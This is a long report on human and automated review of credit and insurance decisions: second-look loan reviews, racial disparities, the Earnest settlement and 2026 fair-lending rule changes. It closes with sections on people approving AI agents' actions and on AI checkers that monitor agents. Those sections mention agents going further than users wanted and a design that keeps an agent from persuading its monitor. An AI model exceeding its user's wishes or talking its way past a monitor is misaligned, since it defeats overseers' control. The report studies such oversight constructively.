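The law gives limited protection to a lender that checks its own decisions for discrimination. If the lender runs a self-test, the results are privileged, and examiners shouldn't ask for them. A self-test is a study designed to check compliance that creates information not available from the lender's loan records. Hiring people to pose as borrowers could count. The lender loses the privilege if it discloses the results.

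Analysing existing loan files counts as a "self-evaluation", which isn't protected from examiners. Second-look reviewers normally work from these files, so examiners can probably ask for their records. This gives a nervous lender a reason to keep poor records or skip the review. But a review can also benefit the lender, because FDIC examiners can reduce their own work if a recent self-evaluation covered the same product and proves reliable. They test its reliability by checking 10% of the files, up to 50 for each group.

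### How many denials does it reverse?

There is very little public data on the results of second-look reviews. The 1992 interagency statement reported that an unnamed lender had made loans to 35% of initially rejected applicants after introducing second reviews. It didn't give the number of applicants, their race or how many repaid. Public mortgage data don't identify loans approved on second review, because lenders report only their final decisions.

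The rate at which second-look reviews reverse loan denials is better in one respect than an insurer's reversal rate on appeal, because it doesn't depend on which applicants complained. But it can't show that the second decision was right. A reviewer who knows the bank wants more minority borrowers may approve loans that will fail, which helps neither the bank nor the borrowers.

A lender can learn whether its refusals were mistakes by lending to some of the people it would have refused. An Asian micro-lender whose loans averaged about $450 approved every applicant for a period. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used the results to study the lender's staff, who normally decided without AI. The staff favoured women, partly because they expected women to repay more reliably and partly because they simply preferred them. As staff saw how individual borrowers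 repaid, the expectations mattered less, but the preference remained. In simulations, removing either bias raised profits and narrowed the gap in approval rates between men and women who would have repaid.

More information might similarly help a second reviewer correct a colleague's mistaken expectations, but not the reviewer's own preferences. The disadvantaged group may also not be the one the lender expected, which is another reason to review marginal denials from all applicants. As an experiment, a mortgage lender could give loans to a small random sample of marginal applicants, though it could hardly approve everyone.

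### When rescues narrow the gap

Suppose 10,000 minority and 10,000 white applicants are denied at the Boston study's rates of 17% and 11%. Their approval rates then differ by 6 percentage points. The table shows what happens if a second look reverses 5% of denials in one group and 2% in the other, or 5% in both.

| Denials rescued | Minority denials | White denials | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
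| None | 1,700 | 1,100 | 6.0 points |
| 5% minority, 2% white | 1,615 | 1,078 | 5.4 points |
| 5% in both groups | 1,615 | 1,045 | 5.7 points |
| 2% minority, 5% white | 1,666 | 1,045 | 6.2 points |

Even when reviewers reverse minority denials at two and a half times the rate for white applicants, the gap narrows only from 6.0 to 5.4 points. To close it by reconsidering minority denials alone, they would have to reverse 600 of the 1,700, or about 35%. It is a coincidence that the unnamed lender reported the same percentage in 1992.

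When two groups have the same number of applicants, the gap in their denial rates narrows whenever reviewers overturn more denials in the group with more denials, even if they overturn a smaller share of them. Suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants from each group and initially denies 3,000 minority applicants and 1,000 white ones. Overturning 2% of the minority denials helps 60 people, while overturning 5% of the white denials helps 50. The gap falls from 20 to 19.9 percentage points, even though denied white applicants were two and a half times as likely to have the decision overturned. A lender that reported only the narrower gap would hide this disparity.

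If second-look reviewers reverse denials at different rates for different groups, that doesn't prove discrimination. If the first underwriters were too strict with minority applicants, more of those denials were mistakes, and a fair reviewer should reverse more of them. Distinguishing fair corrections from discrimination requires comparing similar files from each group.

### Do human decisions widen racial gaps?

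A second look by a person can reduce discrimination only if that person is fairer than whoever decided first. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) compared lenders' final mortgage decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems such as Fannie Mae's. These systems don't take race into account, but they recommended approval less often for minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. Part of the gap in approval rates therefore existed before any person made a decision.

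After Bhutta and colleagues accounted for the risk factors in their data, minority applicants were still denied 1 to 2 percentage points more often. They then used the automated recommendations to look for risk factors missing from the data. If software that ignores race still recommends approving fewer minority applicants than the recorded facts would predict, it is probably responding to other facts about their finances. Such factors explained at least some of the remaining gap. The 2024 version of *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* concludes that unequal treatment has played a smaller part in recent years than earlier research suggested.

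This leaves less for a second look to correct. If a lender refuses 150 of every 1,000 minority applicants, a gap of 1 to 2 points is 10 to 20 of those refusals, or 7% to 13%. Reviewers may also find ordinary mistakes, but those can affect applicants of any race, so correcting them wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap.

In a 2021 draft, Bhutta and colleagues note that lenders often set tougher standards than the automated systems do. A second reviewer who applies the lender's standard will usually confirm the denial. The FDIC's list of marginal denials includes people who met common industry standards but not the lender's own, so second-look reviews could sensibly start with applications that the automated system would approve but the lender refuses. Approving them consistently would mean relaxing the lender's standard for everyone.

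Another study, using somewhat older data, found more discrimination. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable others (106 rejections instead of 100, for example), while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The researchers estimated that discrimination by loan officers denied loans to between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applicants from 2009 to 2015, though it declined over that period. They thought bias was the only plausible explanation because a guarantee protected the lenders against default, so refusing these applicants only lost them money. But the estimate depends on how comparable the applicants were, and Bhutta and colleagues' missing risk factors are a reason for caution. Minority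 borrowers also paid more under algorithmic lending, and a second look at denials doesn't help people who are approved for overpriced loans.

The Paycheck Protection Program, which lent to small American businesses during the pandemic, offers a cleaner test because the government guaranteed the loans. Private lenders still chose which firms to serve, but they faced no credit risk and so couldn't justify refusing a firm by saying it might not repay. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. After traditional banks automated their loan processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* reports that these firms were least likely to get loans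 from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgment probably mattered most.

Howell and colleagues say that automation also made smaller loans possible and let banks serve customers further away. A second look at denials would provide neither benefit. It helps only people who have applied and been refused, so it would not help a business owner who never found a bank willing to handle a small loan.

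These studies suggest that human discretion can widen racial gaps and that the size of the effect varies between markets. None of them compares lenders that use second looks with lenders that don't. A second underwriter may also share the first one's bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people's own preferences influenced their choices with or without advice from software.

### Underwriters' overrides at Earnest

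In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations of unfair lending in Massachusetts. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes in unusual detail how Earnest used both people and models to make lending decisions.

Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. But according to the settlement, underwriters could override both recommendations until 2018, without written rules and without regularly recording why. A five-page appendix listed factors for them to consider but didn't explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could give an applicant who worked at a top law firm a lower rate than the model's score called for. Some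 applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

A second look at Earnest might have caught such inconsistencies if the reviewer had compared similar files. But a second underwriter with the same five-page list might only have added another arbitrary opinion. The reviewer would also have struggled to learn the reason for the first decision. Employees chose denial reasons from a menu, and when the real reason wasn't on it, they picked another. When the software failed to produce a reason, an employee had to work out why the model had rejected the applicant without being able to see how it worked.

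The attorney general also objected to some of the automated rules. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which made it more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants. A reviewer comparing files from the same college would not have noticed this, because the rule treated all of those applicants alike. Until June 2023, another rule automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before they could submit a full application, so a second look that began with the underwriters' denials would have missed them.

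The underwriters may still have influenced decisions after they lost the power to override. The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions.

Earnest's settlement doesn't forbid overrides or require second looks. If Earnest still uses human judgment, it must train the underwriters in fair-lending law, monitor their decisions every year, and have controls to ensure that overrides don't discriminate. It must also keep records of each application for four years, including the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the result and any later default. Earnest could use these records to calculate how often people changed the model's decisions and how the approved loans turned out, but the settlement doesn't require it to publish these figures.

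### A second look by software

A lender could also have a second model review the denials. Software can read all 800 refused car-loan applications rather than just the marginal ones, and fatigue won't make it stricter. But it may repeat the first model's mistakes, particularly if both were trained on the same data.

Suppose the first model wrongly refuses 100 applicants and the second model also refuses 90 of them. The second model can then correct at most 10 of the errors. An underwriter who phoned the applicants might correct 30 if he had time to call them all, but only 6 if he could handle one file in five and chose them at random. (These numbers are invented.) He would do better if software picked out refused applicants who closely resemble approved ones, and he then checked whether there was a good reason for the different decisions.

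A second model can also discriminate. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports an experiment at Lehigh University with commercial large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The researchers thought the bias might be simple to reduce. Newer models may behave quite differently, but a lender can repeat the experiment with the model it plans to use.

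The same test is much harder to run on a person, who would probably recognise a file that came back with only the applicant's race changed. A lender might also be able to claim the self-test privilege for a test with invented applicants, because it creates new information. The privilege would not normally cover a review of real denials.

### What the 2026 rule changes

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, a lender treats someone differently because of race or another protected characteristic. In disparate impact, a lender applies the same practice to everyone, but the practice disproportionately harms a protected group and has no adequate business justification. The objection to Earnest's use of college default rates was that it caused disparate impact.

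For decades, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised both disparate treatment and disparate impact. In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the act's text lacks the language about effects that has supported disparate-impact claims under other laws. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s that did endorse the idea.

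Supervision had already begun to change. The joint *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) included a section D, "Disparate Impact and Credit Scoring Algorithms". The credit scoring part of the FDIC's August 2025 version has no section D. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, describes the new rule as one of several moves by the Trump administration to curb fair-lending supervision and enforcement.

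Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, are private companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). BLDS sells statistical analysis to banks and SolasAI develops software, so they presumably fear that lenders will now pay for less testing. The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects that the losing side will appeal and that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the second in that state on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*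 (2026).

The rule weakens the case for second looks, but lenders still have good reasons to do them. A reviewer who compares similar files is looking mainly for disparate treatment, which remains illegal. Mortgage lenders must also obey the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims. State officials can still act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest, although that case relied partly on ECOA. A lender may also want the good customers it would otherwise have refused.

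The rule makes it riskier to reserve second looks for minority applicants, which regulators suggested in 1992. Lenders could also help particular groups through special purpose credit programs, but under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* they can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. In June 2026 the bureau withdrew its earlier guidance on these programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). The FDIC's August 2025 text still permits a lender to check minority denials against similar approvals, but a lender worried about accusations of racial preference would be safer reviewing every marginal denial.

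Outside mortgages, federal credit regulators no longer give lenders much reason to test the rules and models that produce denials. If a model penalises applicants for something like their college's default rate, a second reviewer may apply the penalty just as consistently as the first, so someone has to check whether the penalty predicts repayment well enough to justify its effect.

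## What the evidence implies for human oversight of more capable AI

Most of the software described so far is fairly simple. Cigna's PxDx compares codes with a list, and the American car lender replaced its underwriters with a regression equation. Newer AI is faster and more accurate, and it can act as an agent that carries out a long series of steps by itself.

The findings about working conditions should apply best to more capable AI, because they don't depend on how good the software is. A naviHealth coordinator with a target of staying within 1% of a forecast would have the same reason to follow it if it were more accurate. Faster software could also increase time pressure by giving the same number of reviewers more decisions to check.

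The findings about accuracy are less likely to hold for more capable AI. Reviewers helped most when they knew something the software didn't, such as why someone was suing an applicant. An agent that can phone the applicant and ask for a missing letter could collect much of this information itself. Reviewers would then lose their main advantage, though they could still explain decisions and take responsibility for them.

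### When errors become rare

Overrides reduce the number of errors only if the reviewer's selectivity exceeds (1 − *e*) / *e*, where *e* is the software's error rate. The last column of the table shows how many correct decisions a reviewer can wrongly override before review adds more errors than it removes, assuming the reviewer catches half of the software's errors.

| Software's error rate | Selectivity needed | Wrong overrides allowed per 100,000 correct decisions |
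|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 5,600 |
| 2% | 49 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 199 | about 250 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 50 |

If software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer can wrongly override at most one in every 2,000 correct decisions without doing more harm than good. Few people are that consistent in work that calls for judgment.

People also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. This is partly sensible, because when nine in ten cells are harmless, a doubtful one probably is too, and calling it harmless avoids a false alarm. But the same tendency in reviewers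 leaves less protection for the few people whose cases were decided wrongly.

Reviewers may not get better with practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand work to AI gradually lose the skills and attention they need to check it.

One reason to keep reviewers anyway is that a rare error may do great harm. Suppose software makes a million decisions and gets 0.1% of them wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors but wrongly override 1% of the correct decisions. They fix 500 errors and create 9,990. Review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 20 times as much harm as a wrong override, as wrongly refusing cancer treatment might.

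Errors may also come in groups, because one fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of customers. This makes even weak reviewers more useful. If they have a 2% chance of noticing the fault in each affected file, and these chances are independent, the chance that somebody notices it within 100 affected files is about 87%. The firm can then correct the other affected decisions, provided that someone tells the people who run the model. But if the fault doesn't show on the reviewers' screens, they won't find it however many files they check.

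An error rate also describes only past cases. Software that was wrong in 0.1% of cases last year may be wrong in 5% after a recession or a change in the law. Human underwriters seem to have helped American car lenders when the pandemic began, but people who have spent years agreeing with nearly perfect software may not notice when it starts making more mistakes.

For agents, the error rate depends on what counts as one decision. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a task takes 50 steps, about 5% of tasks will contain a mistake. A reviewer needs a selectivity of 999 to check every step, but only about 20 to check whole tasks. It may therefore be better to give people fewer, larger things to check, though some mistakes cause harm before the task is finished.

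### How people approve the actions of agents

Software developers already supervise agents every day, approving or refusing commands that a coding agent may stop partway through a task to ask permission to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

Most commands are harmless, so the 97% doesn't show that users are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.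 Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make automatic checking the default. Still, ordinary users would have to refuse such commands nearly four times as often as the testers did to catch half of them.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of AI agent action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, as 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much people used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how many requests they approved.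 The sample wasn't representative, and people may understate their own carelessness.

Reviewers may also overestimate how carefully they have checked. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it visibly failed a check, but when it passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. A wrongful denial of credit is usually this second kind of error, because nothing on the underwriter's screen flags it.

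Approving an agent's command differs from reviewing a loan file. An underwriter gets one application with its supporting documents and may have days to decide. A developer may get hundreds of requests in a day while working on something else. The requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show the command but not its effect on the user's files, so approving an ordinary-looking script authorises whatever code is inside it.

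The stakes differ too. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own AI to classify nearly a million agent actions and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval requests should show whether the user can undo the action, which would help people save their attention for the requests that matter. Developers also often suffer the consequences of approving a bad command, unlike underwriters who approve a bad denial.

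The developers' approvals therefore resemble Cigna's batches of 50 denials more than the Zhejiang officers' half-hour meetings with borrowers. They show how little attention people pay to a long run of similar requests, but not how well an underwriter would judge a complete file.

### A person in every decision

In California, only a clinician may deny care on grounds of medical necessity. No other arrangement gives each patient someone who could notice that she is an exception before the denial takes effect. The rule also makes denying care in bulk slow and expensive.

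It is hard to find enough people who will review AI decisions properly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents act too quickly and too often for the person who is legally responsible to control them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that even effective oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using an agent. Firms then have a strong incentive to employ only a few reviewers who sign off quickly.

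Legislators can reduce the burden by requiring human review only for decisions that hurt someone. Medicare Advantage insurers deny fewer than one in ten prior authorization requests, so a doctor who reviews only the proposed denials could spend more than ten times as long on each. But insurers may hire fewer doctors unless the law also limits how many denials each one reviews.

### People for referred cases and appeals

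Another approach is to let software decide the clear cases and send people the rest, as German banks do with yellow lights. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar approach in some coding agents, which act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask permission only to go outside it. People get fewer requests, and each is more likely to deserve their attention.

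Human review of selected cases works only if the software can flag the ones it might get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching the same reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A bank that compared only accuracy would have overlooked a large difference in staff costs.

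Reviewers also have to improve on the model's decisions in the cases they receive. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model had got right, but the gain on those it had got wrong was too small to distinguish from chance. When people saw the model's wrong answers, they adopted them more than half the time. A bank could avoid this by sending the underwriter the file without a recommendation, as McLaughlin and Spiess proposed for borderline cases.

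This approach works worst when the software is confident and wrong, because those cases never reach a person. Appeals can catch some of them, but most people don't appeal. A simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. It counted how many jurisdictions could bring payment errors in SNAP, the American food aid programme, down to a target. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect and people reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the target. Making the AI flag all of those errors raised the number to 21. Keeping the weaker AI and adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised it to 25. These results come from a simulation, not an actual programme, but they show why a firm should review some of the cases its software does not flag.

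### Overseeing the system

Green would focus oversight mainly on whether to use the software at all, rather than on individual decisions. This is suited to catching faults that no single file can reveal, such as Earnest's penalty for attending a college with a high default rate. It also scales well, since correcting a rule changes every later decision without anyone reading the files.

Anthropic argues along similar lines that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action of an agent. In its February analysis, new users of the coding agent let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were watching and stepping in when necessary. They may also have interrupted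 more because they gave the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test, while checking an agent's work in medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. An insurer can't check a claim denial by running it, as a programmer can with code.

A firm that oversees the whole system usually reviews a sample of its decisions. The European Union report on human oversight warns that this review happens after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors in cases outside the sample may never be corrected. If a lender reviews 1% of its refusals and finds one mistake, it has probably missed about 99 more. It can fix the model for future applicants, but it should also look for the mistakes it missed, and no sampling rule guarantees that it will.

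### AI that checks AI

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, an automatic AI checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions. Adding the testers to the checker would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16. So the commands the checker missed were mostly hard for people to spot as well.

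The checker does worse on subtler problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake, so it was about 200 times as likely to block a harmful action as an ordinary one. At that ratio, it prevents more errors than it causes if at least one action in 200 or so is harmful. Because a mistaken block usually leads only to another attempt, the checker can be worth having even when harmful actions are much rarer.

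In this design, the checker receives the user's request and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. An insurer could similarly have a second program read the patient's record without the first program's summary, which would also address Mello and colleagues' worry about AI-written summaries.

*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that AI monitors face the same risks as the AI they monitor, so both may share a blind spot, like two lending models trained on the same data. A patient also can't hold a program responsible, so a firm that relies on one still needs a person or company to answer for the result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

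These four approaches protect against different failures, and a lender could combine them. It might have a second model check every refusal, let underwriters decide cases where they can learn something by calling the applicant, and audit a random sample of the rest. The AI Act's requirement of effective oversight doesn't settle which combination is good enough, so a regulator needs a way to test the result.

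### Making a mandate testable

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that tests of oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, and whether the situation recovers. Having an approval step does not establish any of these things.

Planting errors is the most direct way to test reviewers, and it becomes more necessary as software improves. A regulator needs roughly 200 errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. If the software is wrong in 0.1% of cases, finding 200 natural errors requires correctly re-deciding about 200,000 files, while 200 altered files can be planted in a few months of ordinary work. Airports already use this method, and Anthropic's test shows that it works for agents' commands.

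Planted cases may also improve people's performance. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had people on a medical crowdsourcing platform sort images of cells, 20% of which were cancerous. The platform mixed in practice images, for which it revealed the right answer. When 50% of the practice images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the main task but probably raised more false alarms. None of the studies described here tested this with loan officers or medical directors. For people reviewing very accurate software, the extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit. A firm could also plant errors that are easy to spot, so the regulator should choose the planted cases.

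The health department's inspector general has shown that re-reviewing a random sample of decisions is practical, but it re-reviewed only denials. A regulator checking for rubber-stamping would sample cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software and have someone who doesn't know the outcome review them again. If the software is very accurate, most such samples will contain almost no errors. The European Union report suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, which makes the search more efficient. Part of the sample should still be purely random so that it can also catch errors the software made with high confidence.

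Adding reviewers to each case doesn't reliably catch more errors. When the students missed 51% of the rare cancerous cells, the majority view of seven students was slightly worse than one student's because most of them tended to make the same mistake. Looking again whenever any reviewer objects would be better. Two reviewers who each miss 51% of errors would then both miss only 26% if their mistakes were independent, but they rarely are.

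According to the European Union report, some radiology departments already ask for the reviewer's own judgment before showing the recommendation, but a legal duty for lenders and insurers to do the same has only been proposed. This approach takes more time, and the firm would have to hide any AI-written summary as well as the recommendation. It also works poorly for AI agents, because a reviewer can't work out in advance what they would have done at each of 50 steps.

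Workload limits are much easier to enforce, because a regulator needs only the number of cases and the hours worked. There is good evidence that long queues do harm, including the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test, but none of the studies here tested a legal limit. A limit can't make reviewers pay attention, but it would have ruled out 3,000 denials in a day. Mitchell and colleagues also want firms to rotate reviewers and maintain reviewers' skills, which would matter more as reviewers make fewer decisions of their own.

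The European Union report proposes that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Regulators have so far published surveys without override rates, so there is no evidence of how firms would respond. If firms published both the share of planted errors their reviewers caught and the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturned, the results would be harder to manipulate than an override rate, because objecting more often would improve the first figure but worsen the second.

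Liability is the least tested of these proposals. If the firm pays for wrong decisions and can't pass the blame to the reviewer, it has a reason to give reviewers enough time and to fix the software. But Laux and Ruschemeier, who want suppliers and the firms that use their systems to share the duty, warn that pressure to avoid automation bias can lead reviewers to reject good recommendations, which also harms customers. Liability also works only if people sue or a regulator acts. A patient wrongly denied a $350 test will seldom sue, so the firm may find it cheaper to pay the occasional claim than to improve its reviews.
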